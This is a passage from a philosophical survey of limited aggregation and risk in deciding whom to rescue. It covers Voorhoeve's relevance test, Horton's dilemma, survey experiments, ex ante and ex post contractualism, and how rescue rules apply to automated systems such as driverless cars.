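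In *On limited aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) thinks circles of this kind are much less troubling, because even utilitarians can get into one. Suppose three candidates want the same prize. The public would be happiest if A won, then B, then C, but C would be devastated to lose to A in particular. A utilitarian might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A third option can also change the choice between the other two. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) adapts a case of Norcross's in which rescuers can help one dying person, a thousand people facing severe impairment, or a million facing mild impairment. The rescuers set off to help the thousand, because the million have no relevant claims while a life is at stake. Then a boulder blocks the way to the dying person. The million's claims are now relevant, so the rescuers should change course, even though they were never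 going to save the dying person.

Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that it would be disrespectful to leave someone to die to spare others mild impairments, but not to spare them severe ones. Whether a dying person is among those we could help therefore affects how we may treat the others. Tomlin finds this convincing too, but raises different objections.

### What people may keep for themselves

Voorhoeve needs to explain why a claim should stop counting just because someone else has a much stronger one. He starts with what people may refuse to sacrifice for others. A person may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, even though a life matters more than a leg, but she may not let the stranger die to avoid a mild migraine. Voorhoeve therefore treats a harm as relevant to a death if the person facing it could permissibly spare herself rather than save the other person's life.

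Taurek also argued from what David may do for himself, and Parfit replied that a bystander doesn't have the same permission. Unlike Taurek, Voorhoeve uses David's permission only to decide whose claims go into the sum, not to let a bystander take anyone's side.

Steuwer borrows this argument and explains why it should appeal to someone who wants to justify the choice to each person. Each migraine sufferer would have had to save the dying person herself, so she can hardly complain when somebody with no personal stake does the same. A rescuer can tell her this, but can't say it to a person facing paraplegia.

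Zhang objects that our permissions can change without affecting whose claims count. Suppose Ann has solemnly promised to save Bob's life if it is ever in danger, even if she would lose both arms by doing so. She may no longer put her arms before his life. But if a third party can save either Ann's arms or Bob's life, Ann's arms surely still count for something, and the arms of many people who had made the same promise would count for a great deal.

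In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) later proposed a somewhat different test, which counts a claim if we could sympathise with the person's desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. This may avoid Zhang's objection, because we can sympathise with someone who wants to keep her arms despite a promise. But sympathy is a vaguer test than permission, and two rescuers may sympathise with different wishes. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Theron Pummer also tries to combine personal permissions with a limit on adding. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), a commentary on the book, concludes that this will take more work than Pummer suggests.

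Zhang's own explanation is that some considerations lose all their force when a more important value is at stake. A stamp collector needs $900 for a rare stamp and would inherit the money if his uncle died. According to Zhang, wanting the stamp gives him no reason at all, not even a weak one, to hasten his uncle's death. Similarly, someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table has misunderstood what kind of value the painting has, whereas a struggling parent who sells it to a buyer who will destroy it has at most misjudged how much value it has. Zhang thinks that letting someone die to prevent headaches is like the mistake with the table, but that paraplegia is serious enough to keep its force when weighed against a death.

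Like Scanlon, Zhang holds that only individuals' reasons, taken one at a time, can justify a way of treating people. Zhang reconciles this view with counting people, which it seems to rule out, by distinguishing between justifying a rule and applying it. Individuals may have reasons, such as wanting equal consideration, to favour a rule under which rescuers count the people they could save.

The stamp and Rembrandt examples are persuasive partly because they are extreme, and they don't help much with intermediate harms. A rescuer would need to know whether a lost finger counts at all against a death, and people who agree about the Rembrandt can still disagree about the finger.

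### One claim against a billion

Voorhoeve's procedure works smoothly when everyone on a side faces the same harm. Tomlin accepted the view until he considered groups whose members face different harms.

Suppose severe impairment has a strength of 10.1, mild impairment has a strength of 2, and the cut-off stays at a tenth. Mild impairment is then relevant to severe impairment but not to death. Side A contains one dying person, with a claim of 100. Side B contains ten people facing severe impairment, with claims totalling 101, so Side B wins narrowly.

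Now suppose one person facing mild impairment joins side A, and a billion such people join side B. The new claim on side A competes with claims to avoid severe impairment, so it is relevant and side A rises to 102. The new claims on side B compete with a claim to avoid death, so they are irrelevant and side B stays at 101. The verdict switches to side A, although side B gained a billion times as many claims of the same strength.

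An appeal to respect doesn't help here, because we were already prepared to let the dying person die for the sake of the ten, and saving a billion others as well shows that person no further disrespect. The verdict in this case also violates what Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that we must give equally strong claims equal weight in deciding whom to save.

We could avoid the problem by comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side. The mild claims are then all irrelevant, and side B wins. But under this rule, finding someone in greater need can make a group less worth saving. Suppose a lifeboat crew can rescue either a hundred people facing mild impairment, whose claims total 200, or ten facing severe impairment, whose claims total 101. The crew heads for the hundred, then learns that there is also a dying person among them. The mild claims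 no longer count, which leaves the dying person's claim of 100 against the ten's 101, so the crew should turn the boat around.

This violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, under which adding a claim to a group shouldn't make the group less worth choosing when the alternative stays the same.

Tomlin tries two more rules, and both break the same principle. One of them makes a claim relevant whenever an equally strong or weaker claim is relevant anywhere in the competition. Suppose we can save either one dying person or 52 people facing mild impairment, and that death counts for 100 and each mild impairment for 2. The mild claims aren't relevant, so we save the dying person. If one person facing mild impairment now joins the dying person's side, her claim is relevant to the equal claims on the other side, so all the mild claims become relevant. The 52 then win by 104 to 102, and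 the dying person is no longer saved because a claim was added to her side.

### Local and global relevance

The philosopher Victor Tadros answered Tomlin by treating relevance as local, so that a claim can be irrelevant to one competing claim and still count against others. Van Gils and Tomlin developed this into a procedure of sequential matching. We take the strongest claim and match it against competing claims that are relevant to it. We then repeat this with the strongest remaining claim until only one side has claims left.

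In Tomlin's case with a billion newcomers, the dying person's 100 cancels nearly all of the 101 on side B. Side A then has one mild claim left, while side B has a billion mild claims and a small remnant of a severe one, so side B wins. In the lifeboat case, the dying person's claim again cancels nearly all of the severe claims, and the hundred mild claims easily outweigh what is left, so the boat keeps going. Van Gils notes that the procedure is ambiguous about which claims to match with which and what to do with partial leftovers like this remnant.

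Kamm's Sore Throat case is a problem for local relevance. We have enough medicine to save either A or B from a lethal illness, and if we save B, the leftover medicine will cure C's sore throat. Under sequential matching, the two deaths offset each other and C's sore throat is the only claim left, so we have to save B. Kamm thinks that a sore throat shouldn't deprive A of an equal chance to live. Someone who agrees needs a global notion of relevance, which excludes a claim too weak to count against a life from the decision altogether, so that we can flip a coin between A and B.

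Tomlin raises the same worry about local relevance on a larger scale. If hundreds of thousands of people will die whichever group we save, and the groups are evenly matched, one person's headache could determine who lives. A defender of local relevance can reply that we have to choose somehow and that curing a headache is better than not curing it. But we could also choose by tossing a coin, which would give everybody an equal chance.

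Steuwer combines the two ideas. We match claims against others that are relevant to them, starting with the strongest, but anyone with a strong claim can veto the use of claims irrelevant to hers if using them would prevent her rescue. In Sore Throat, A can therefore veto C's claim. In the case with a billion newcomers, a veto wouldn't save the dying person, because the ten severe impairments outweigh her claim even without the mild ones. The rule gives plausible answers in all three cases but is more complicated. James Hart, another defender of limited aggregation, thinks an objection from the philosopher Joe Horton still defeats it.

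### Horton's dilemma

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Horton argues that every version of limited aggregation has one of two unacceptable results. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart reconstructs the argument using an example with four hospital wards.

| Ward | Patients | Harm each patient faces |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | death |
| B | 5 | loss of a limb |
| C | 100 | paraplegia |
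| D | 1,000 | loss of a finger |

Hart ranks the harms from most to least serious: death, paraplegia, a lost limb, a lost finger. Two claims at one level match one claim at the level above, so four lost limbs match one death. A claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it. Lost fingers are therefore relevant to paraplegia but not to death.

Suppose a hospital can treat only ward A, where one patient would otherwise die, or ward D, where a thousand fingers would otherwise be lost. It should treat A, because no number of fingers counts against a life. Then the hundred paraplegia patients from ward C move into A, and the five patients from ward B, who would each lose a limb, move into D. If we match the death first, four of the lost limbs offset it. The thousand fingers then outweigh the paraplegias, since 400 would have been enough to match them. The hospital should now switch to D,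 although A gained more patients with more serious conditions. Hart agrees with Horton that this result is unacceptable.

To avoid it, the hospital has to treat A and C when the alternative is treating B and D. But this leads to Horton's other result. In a choice between A and B alone, B wins, because five lost limbs outweigh a death. Between C and D alone, D wins. So A and C each lose separately but win together. Horton's principle of Weak Additivity rules this out, since it implies that two winners combined should beat two losers combined.

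Hart replies that we should accept the reversal but can avoid the switch by matching each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. Lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, so three of the paraplegia claims more than offset the five lost limbs. No remaining claim can count against the death, so the hospital treats A and C.

Hart also thinks this is easier to justify to the patients. It is better to tell someone that we can't save her limb because we are saving others from paraplegia than to tell someone facing paraplegia that we can't help her because we are saving other people's fingers.

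No matching rule avoids the reversal if fingers can outweigh paraplegia but not death. We could also have compared A with D and C with B. The death outweighs the fingers, and the hundred paraplegias outweigh the five lost limbs, so A and C take priority. Whatever the hospital does when the wards combine, its choice contradicts the result of one of the two pairings.

Hart says we should have expected the reversal, because claims affect each other. A football team can be worse than its opponents in every position and still win because its players work well together. Similarly, a death changes which other claims count. He doesn't extend this defence to the switch, where one ward gained more patients than the other and they were also worse off, so its case for help became stronger in every respect. In the reversal, A gains the more serious conditions while B gains the larger number.

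Horton replies to this sort of defence with a case in which whom you save seems to depend on the length of your arms. There are two pairs of buttons. Pressing A or B on the left treats that ward, and so does pressing C or D on the right. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you make two separate choices and press B and then D. If your arms were slightly longer, you could permissibly press A and C together.

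Hart answers that pressing two buttons at once doesn't turn two choices into one. When you press B, you can still press C, whereas in the combined case treating B means also treating D. If a shared wire stopped you from pressing both B and C, you would have to consider all four wards together, however far you could reach.

This deals with the arms, but Hart's view still has a serious problem. A hospital that makes two free choices will treat B and D, leaving one person to die and a hundred with paraplegia. If the wards come as two packages, it must not choose that outcome, even though nobody's condition has changed. Anyone who rejects full aggregation because of what it does to the dying person will find it awkward to leave her to die in one case and not in the other.

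### A fixed threshold

Liao and Lim trace these problems to the idea that a claim's relevance depends on the claims it competes with, and propose a fixed threshold instead. Claims above the threshold always count against each other, and claims below it never count against claims above it. They illustrate this with Liao's list of fundamental conditions, which are the goods, capacities and options that human beings need to pursue things like friendship, knowledge and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb fall above the threshold. Liver spots, grazes, hangovers and a World Cup subscription fall below it, so on their view Jones should be rescued in the Transmitter Room case.

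Under the threshold, all billion claims in Tomlin's case count if mild impairment is above the line, and none count if it is below. The threshold also avoids Horton's reversal, which depends on a harm that can outweigh paraplegia but not death. Liao and Lim avoid circular rankings by breaking Norcross's chain at one fixed point.

Liao and Lim's version conflicts with some of the judgments that made limited aggregation attractive. They place the loss of a finger and a very bad case of flu above the threshold, so enough cases of either could outweigh a death. Hart takes it as given that no number of lost fingers could. For harms below the threshold, Liao and Lim prefer to let us satisfy either set of claims, so we could permissibly cure one person's liver spots rather than a million people's. Two harms of nearly equal seriousness can still fall on different sides of the threshold.

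There is still no agreed version of limited aggregation. Peter Graham's proposal for balancing claims in sequence and Kacper Kowalczyk's *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* both came out in 2024. *Partial Aggregation*, the call for papers by Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé for a 2025 workshop in Manchester, lists as an open question whether the view is consistent or collapses into one of its rivals. The abstract of Mann's doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026), still begins from the observation that many of us accept adding up harms in some cases and resist it in others.

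### What people think

Defenders of limited aggregation rely heavily on what seems obvious about particular cases. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff tested whether other people find the same things obvious. They ran three online experiments with 383 participants in total and analysed the answers of 324, after excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks or answered too quickly.

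In the first experiment, they recruited 127 people in the United States and kept 77. The participants read about a hospital manager, Dr Smith, who could afford one new operating room. It could treat ten patients per quarter with a serious condition or a larger number with a milder one. Participants either stated how many milder cases would justify choosing them or answered that no number would. The conditions were:

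- acute appendicitis, which kills without treatment
- a meningioma, a growth in the lining of the brain that causes constant and often severe headaches but doesn't shorten life
- knee damage, with an hour of aching a day
- a ganglion cyst on the hand, which hurts mildly about once a month.

The table shows how many participants said that no number would be enough.

| More serious condition | Against meningioma | Against knee damage | Against ganglion cyst |
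|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Meningioma | | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | | | 86% |

Kneer and Viehoff count as partial aggregators the 58% of participants who answered "no number" for some pairs but not all. Another 39% gave that answer every time, and 3% never did. This is strong evidence that few people accept full aggregation. It is weaker evidence for limited aggregation, since someone who answered "no number" for five pairs out of six counts as a partial aggregator. Even for the two closest conditions, meningioma and knee damage, more than half gave that answer. The experiment didn't include paraplegia, which philosophers usually use to show that adding is sometimes right. Some participants may also have ticked the "no number" box because it was easier than thinking of a number.

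Kneer and Viehoff recruited 115 people for the second experiment, which adapted Sore Throat, and kept 109. Cobras have bitten Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and Sally has one dose of antidote. Ms Smith's husband is healthy. In one version, Mr Jones has a headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally also has an aspirin. In the other, a mosquito has given him a disease that will cause a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treats it immediately.

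When Mr Jones had only the brief headache, 55% thought Sally should flip a coin. When he faced weekly headaches, 22% thought so, and 67% wanted her to save Ms Jones and treat her husband.

Kneer and Viehoff conclude that local relevance conflicts with common sense, because it requires Sally to save Ms Jones even in the version with the brief headache. But the version with weekly headaches is a problem for global relevance. In the first experiment, 94% of participants would not let any number of cysts, which cause mild monthly pain, outweigh ten deaths. If most people would say the same about mild weekly headaches, they agree with defenders of local relevance that a harm can be too small to count against a life but large enough to break a tie between two lives. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different participants and different complaints.

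The third experiment tested Voorhoeve's rationale on 138 of the 141 people recruited. They first read about a hospital near a sawmill that could either save many severed fingers each quarter or save one patient with a deadly head injury. About 66% said that no number of fingers could justify letting the patient die. They then imagined being able to rescue someone from a burning building only by injuring themselves, and chose the worst injury they would be morally required to accept. The scale went from nothing, through a brief headache, a bruised ankle, a toe and a finger, up to anything less serious than death.

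If Voorhoeve is right, people who think that fingers don't count against a life should also think they must give up a finger to save a life. But among those who had refused to add up fingers, about 41% said their duty stopped short of losing a finger, and 24% said they had to accept anything short of death. The correlation between the two sets of answers was small, at 0.16, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

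Kneer and Viehoff conclude that their data don't clearly support Voorhoeve's explanation, but one of their comparisons gives it some support. Among people willing to add up fingers, 60% set the limit below a finger, compared with 41% among those who weren't, a statistically significant difference. A weak connection therefore seems more likely than none. As Kneer and Viehoff point out, Voorhoeve's argument is about what people are actually permitted to keep for themselves, so a survey can't refute it. But it would be harder to defend a public health policy on this basis if much of the public accepts the policy's verdicts but rejects the reason for them.

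### What a program would still need

A hospital's software usually has to allocate a budget rather than choose between two fixed groups. Tomlin imagines a hospital with $1 million, two patients who each need a $500,000 operation to survive, and a billion people who each need a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. The hospital could afford to help any two of these people, so no two are strictly in competition. There are therefore no competing claims under step 2 of Voorhoeve's procedure, even though the hospital can't help everyone.

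The obvious repair is to compare every claim with the strongest one in the whole pool, but this can let a claim that is already met determine which other claims count. According to Tomlin, a Dutch proposal for setting health priorities takes roughly this approach. Suppose one dying patient is cheap to save, some patients with severe impairments are extremely expensive to treat, and a great many with mild impairments are cheap to treat. The program saves the dying patient and spends the rest of its budget on the severe impairments, because mild impairments are irrelevant when compared with a death. The dying patient's rescue is already assured at that point, but if she had not been in the pool, the program would have treated the mild impairments instead.

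Tomlin also considers dividing the budget into a series of smaller contests. Suppose the hospital has $1 million and can treat one dying patient for $500,000, 40 patients with severe impairments for $25,000 each, or 10,000 patients with mild impairments for $100 each. Ten severe impairments outweigh a death, and ten mild ones outweigh a severe one. The first $500,000 could save the dying patient or treat 20 severe impairments, so it goes to the 20. Each remaining $25,000 could treat one severe impairment or 250 mild ones, so the rest goes to 5,000 patients with mild impairments. The dying patient can complain that the second $500,000 would have saved her but went to patients whose claims are too weak to count against hers. Tomlin doesn't settle whether this would be disrespectful.

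Even with a rule for budgets, the program would need a relevance threshold. Suppose that losing a finger has a strength of 5 and death has a strength of 100. If a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as a death to count against it, no number of lost fingers will outweigh a death, but if a twentieth is enough, 21 lost fingers will. Voorhoeve's test would set the threshold by what people may refuse to give up, but answers in the burning-building experiment clustered at two very different points, a bruised ankle and anything short of death.

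The threshold also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose a million people each have a claim of 10.2, and the program estimates each claim at 9.9. A plain sum would be about 3% too low. With a threshold of 10, the total would be zero instead of 10.2 million.

The program would also need exchange rates between the harms that do count. If paraplegia has a strength of 60, two cases outweigh a death, but if it has a strength of 20, it takes six. Health economists who aggregate fully already have a method for this, the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by the person's health. Tomlin and Hart stipulate the rates in their examples. Kneer and Viehoff asked people for numbers, but most participants refused to give one. A programmer who used their survey would have to set the rate between appendicitis and ganglion cysts from the answers of about five people.

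## Risk and harms to people nobody can yet name

In the examples of hospital wards and budgets, the chooser knows who will suffer what, but policymakers seldom do. Suppose a government can give a million people a vaccine against a mild illness. Each person gains 0.01 units of welfare from it but runs an independent one-in-a-million risk of dying, and anyone who dies loses 100 units.

The risk reduces each person's expected benefit by 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001 units, so everybody's prospects still improve by 0.0099 units. But the vaccine kills one person on average. The chance that everybody survives is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%, so somebody will probably die.

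If we judge the policy ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, nobody has a complaint, because everybody expects to gain. If we judge it ex post, by how people fare once the outcome is known, the victim has a complaint of 100, which is 10,000 times what anyone else gained. The victim's complaint then prevails under pairwise comparison, and also under limited aggregation, because gains of 0.01 are too small to count against a life.

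Utilitarians don't have to choose between these views, because they get 9,900 whether they add up a million improvements of 0.0099 or subtract the average loss of 100 from the total gain of 10,000. The choice matters to people who want to limit how far gains and losses to different people can be added together.

### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that contractualists should judge ex ante. Rüger (2018) attacks this view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, which also sets out Frick's main example. In it, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines. The table uses Rüger's figures of 10 for a healthy life, 8 for life with a paralysed leg and 0 for death.

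| | What happens | Expected welfare of each child |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 |
| Vaccine 2 | each child has an independent 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 9.99 |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 children whose names we know die, and the rest stay healthy | 0 for the 1,000, 10 for the rest |

Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. He asks us to imagine that Ann is the only patient. If we care only about her, we should give her Vaccine 2, because 9.99 is more than 8. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so we can tell each of them, including the ones who die, that we acted in their best interest. We can't say this to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 is certain to fail.

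An ex post contractualist picks Vaccine 1, because about 1,000 children will die under either of the others and each death is a far worse loss than a paralysed leg. This choice is hard to defend, since it paralyses a leg in each of a million children to avoid a risk that every one of them has good reason to take. Scanlon originally judged such policies ex post but, according to Rüger, has since changed his position and credited Frick.

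We may owe the victims more than an explanation of why the risk was worth taking. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why people injured by a useful but risky practice should receive compensation. If the risk was already justified to them, it is unclear what the compensation is for.

### Losing the list of names

In Rüger's variation on Vaccine 3, we have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine can't help, but the computer has lost the results. Each child now has a 99.9% chance of being fine, so by Frick's argument we may give the vaccine, although we could not when we had the list. Frick accepts something close to this, since he thinks we may go ahead if identifying the children would be very expensive.

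Another of Rüger's cases shows the oddity more clearly. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. The thicker glass of those 25 boxes will deflect the bullets, but each hostage inside will be left with a disfigurement that lowers their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists tell us to save her, because her loss of 10 is much larger than the 0.5 anyone else would lose.

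Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. If the villain shoots at the last box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of a welfare level of 10, for an expected welfare of about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each has a 25 in 26 chance of 9.5 and a 1 in 26 chance of 10, for an expected welfare of about 9.52. Shooting at the last box is therefore in every hostage's interest ex ante, and Frick's view implies that we should let the person inside die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

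On Frick's view, Zeta has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the last box. But we could also describe her as "the person in the last box", who is certain to die. In *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017), Anna Mahtani argues that people's prospects can depend on how we describe them. The principle that we should choose whatever improves everybody's prospects then gives inconsistent results until we say which descriptions are allowed.

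Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, allows any description that already fits one definite person when we choose. A hostage described as "the person in the last box" therefore has a full-strength complaint even if we don't know their name. "Whoever the roulette ball will hit" is ruled out if the wheel is truly random, because it doesn't yet fit anyone definite. Steuwer calls this view objective ex ante contractualism because it uses the risks people actually face, not our ignorance about them.

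Steuwer's view repairs the ex ante view in the opaque boxes case, but it struggles with a case in which a government can stop a deadly comet in only two ways. It must either cause Bob Johnson in Florida to lose a leg or enter 40 million Californians in a lottery that will kill exactly one of them. Steuwer's view permits the lottery. The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks the government should cause Johnson to lose his leg instead, and many people will agree, since the lottery is certain to kill someone.

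Ex post views support protecting that Californian, but Steuwer shows that they face problems in two similar cases. In each row of the table, every Californian has the same one-in-40-million risk.

| | How the risk works | Average deaths | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | exactly one person dies | 1 | 100% |
| Guns | each person faces a separate random gun | 1 | 63% |
| Gas | everybody dies or nobody does | 1 | 1 in 40 million |

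An ex post view might give a complaint to whoever turns out worst off and discount it by the chance that nobody is harmed. The complaint is then at full strength in Wheel and almost nothing in Gas, so the government should take Bob's leg in Wheel but not in Gas, although one person dies on average in both. We could treat the cases alike by adding up 40 million tiny complaints in Gas, but then we would have to explain why we can't also add up the football viewers' complaints against Jones in the transmitter room. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the ex ante and ex post views by counting both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they have to live under.

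### Deciding as if we knew

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against the ex ante view without relying on contractualism. Adam and Bill are ten-year-olds who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both boys with a considerable impairment, at a welfare level of 0.8. The second would leave one boy with perfect sight, at 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, and each boy has an even chance of either outcome.

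The gamble is worth (1 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.825 to each boy, so it is in both boys' interest ex ante. But Teresa thinks that when we know who will get what, we should prefer 0.8 for both to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other, because it helps the worse-off boy. If she knew which boy would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake, whether that was Adam or Bill. She already knows what she would choose with full information, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational for her to choose anything else now.

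The same principle settles the case of the opaque boxes. If we could see inside the last box, we would save the person in it, whoever it was, so we should save them without looking. The principle also means that there is no advantage in losing the children's test results.

The principle gives no guidance when only one person's interests are at stake. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would prefer the gamble if she knew he would win and the safe medicine if she knew he would lose, so she couldn't tell in advance which she would prefer if fully informed. The principle is also compatible with fairness, because Teresa can count each boy's equal chance as part of the outcome, as in Diamond's coin toss.

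The argument is fragile because it works only if Teresa would prefer the equal medicine in every possible outcome. If the risky medicine also had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving both boys perfect sight, a fully informed Teresa would sometimes choose it, and the principle would no longer apply. For the same reason, the principle does not apply to the vaccine at the start of this section, because there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. Teresa could still refuse the gamble by giving priority to the worse off and averaging over the outcomes, but that is a stronger assumption than the one Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend. It also means giving up the premise from which Harsanyi derived utilitarianism, that society should prefer whatever everybody prefers.

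Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to breast cancer screening. In 2009, a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged the expected harms to each woman slightly greater than the expected benefits, but without screening more women would die early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors shouldn't advise a woman to have a test that is bad for her on balance. But they think public officials also have a duty to the women who will end up worst off, and might therefore move money from services that help every woman a little into reducing false alarms, until the test's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms.

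### Small chances of many deaths

Philosophers designed limited aggregation for choices without risk, and Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that it needs extending to cover risky ones. It would be absurd to treat the tiny chance of killing someone on a drive to buy popcorn as seriously as a certain death. Yet if enough people make such trips, someone will be killed, even though each driver gains only a trivial benefit.

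Lazar tests five extensions of a rule that differs slightly from Voorhoeve's, and thinks the last is the most promising. Lazar compares a person's interest with a whole group of relevant competing interests, because a duty to rescue can depend on how many people it would help. For example, someone might have to give up saving both her own legs if that would let enough other people each keep one.

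In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) asks whether to save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Removing the risk saves 800 people on average. On the usual ex ante view, the New Yorkers' claims don't count because each is tiny. On many ex post views, they don't count because it is so unlikely that anyone in New York will die.

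Emma Curran made this point in 2022 about small chances of benefiting future generations. The point is a problem for longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to improving the far future, because the case for reducing a remote risk of catastrophe often depends on adding up small chances of benefit for enormous numbers of people. Her 2025 article *Longtermism and Aggregation* is about the same conflict.

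Francis thinks we should protect 800 New Yorkers, whom a lottery will pick from eight million, rather than one identified man, Ted. He argues against the ex ante view because it would save Ted instead. Frick replies that claims are only one part of morality, and that we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they are. Lazar objects that if we simply add up these reasons, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. Francis concludes that Frick still needs what everyone was looking for, a rule for deciding which risks to add up.

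On Francis's own view, a small risk of death is still relevant when weighed against a certain death, because death is at stake in both. The probability only reduces how much the claim adds to the total. Eight million claims, each at one ten-thousandth of full strength, therefore add up to the equivalent of 800 deaths, compared with 100 for the Texans.

Steuwer had already criticised this sort of proposal. Suppose we can save either of two people, but saving one means calling an ambulance, which puts other road users at a tiny risk of death. If such risks always count against a life, the risk to road users would decide who lives, much as the sore throat did in Kamm's example. Francis's argument against ex post views also implies, surprisingly, that 99 million broken fingers can count against a lottery that is 99% certain to kill somebody, provided each of its 99 million entrants holds only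 one ticket. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give up the idea that we decide which claims are relevant by comparing people one at a time.

### A corridor of buttons

Horton's ward example, which involves no risk, was an argument against limited aggregation. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues from cases involving risk that no version of the view can be adequate. The argument goes roughly as follows, where n is an enormous number.

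1. You can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-n chance that somebody else will die. You should snap, since people rightly take such risks when they drive to buy aspirin for others.
2. You then walk down a corridor with n buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with n tickets. The winner will die.
3. Pressing any one button is just like snapping your fingers, so you may press each of them.
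4. If you press them all, you cure n headaches and exactly one person dies.
5. So you may also cure n headaches with a single snap that will kill one random person.

Limited aggregation forbids the last snap because, on this view, no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Dougherty (2013) made a similar argument earlier in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, in which the person with the headache also runs the risk.

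An ex ante theorist can accept the conclusion, because each person who might die has only a one-in-n chance of dying and so has a weaker claim than someone with a headache. But Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same difficulty arises even without risk. Suppose 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. You know you will face three choices about people on six islands.

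| | One option | The other option | What limited aggregation recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | save 2 lives | save 40 arms | the arms |
| Tuesday | save 80 arms | save 1,600 fingers | the fingers |
| Wednesday | save 3,200 fingers | save 1 life | the life |

By Wednesday evening you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. With the opposite choices you would have saved twice as many of each. If you had faced a single choice between these two results, you would obviously have had to pick the one that saved more.

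Wu thinks the fault lies in the principles that connect single choices to sequences. We can judge each choice by its own effects, or compare whole sequences and follow the best plan. Horton's argument relies on the first method to justify pressing each button and on the second to treat all the presses as one act. Wu argues that this combination also fails in cases that involve no aggregation between people. In one such case, a machine gives you electric shocks on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each turn of the dial adds pain that you can barely notice and pays you $10,000. Every turn seems worth taking, but by the end you have $10 million and are in such agony that you would have been better off not starting.

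Supporters of limited aggregation therefore have to pick one method. If they judge each day separately, they save half as many people as they could have. They also have to explain why they should accept an offer on Monday to save the larger groups all at once. If they follow the best plan, Monday's decision can depend on whether they expect to live until Wednesday. Horton raises both objections. Wu fairly answers that each is persuasive only to someone who already accepts the other method, but supporters are still left with one of these results.

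### One user and a hundred devices

A human driver makes one choice at a time, but a programmer who writes the rule for a driverless car decides in advance how every car running that software will act. An automated system makes decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear whether it stands in for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of copies. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem.

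Thoma illustrates this with an automated rescue centre. It can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another with a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second accident would save 1.5 lives on average. Someone who makes this choice once could still reasonably prefer to be sure of saving one person.

For a designer who has to settle a hundred independent choices of this kind, the safe rule saves 100 people and the risky rule saves 150 on average. The risky rule does worse only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer. The chance that it does worse is 50% for a single choice, about 17% for ten and about 0.04% for a hundred, so a designer who chooses the safe option in all hundred cases will almost certainly save fewer people.

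Thoma doesn't say which position is right. One reason to take the user's position is that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across a whole fleet. Another is that people who disagree about ethics might each want their own settings. But if every owner chooses a car that protects its passengers at other people's expense, all of them may be less safe than if they had agreed on a setting that gave more weight to others.

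The calculation supports designers who maximise the average number of lives saved, but it doesn't show that they may trade lives for small conveniences. Suppose merging into traffic more aggressively saves each passenger ten seconds and has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing someone. A single passenger might think the risk trivial. Over a billion merges, the designer can expect ten deaths and about 317 years of saved time, in ten-second pieces. She knows the total much better than the passenger does, but she still needs a moral view about whether those seconds can count against the deaths.

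The hundred rescues also have to be independent. Cars that share software can share a fault, and then their risks are more like the gas than Steuwer's guns. Adding more cars makes the average more predictable when accidents are unrelated, but it doesn't help against an error that affects every car on the same day.

### German law and driverless cars

In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The court held that this would treat the innocent people on board as mere objects in an operation to save others, violating their human dignity even though they would probably die soon anyway.

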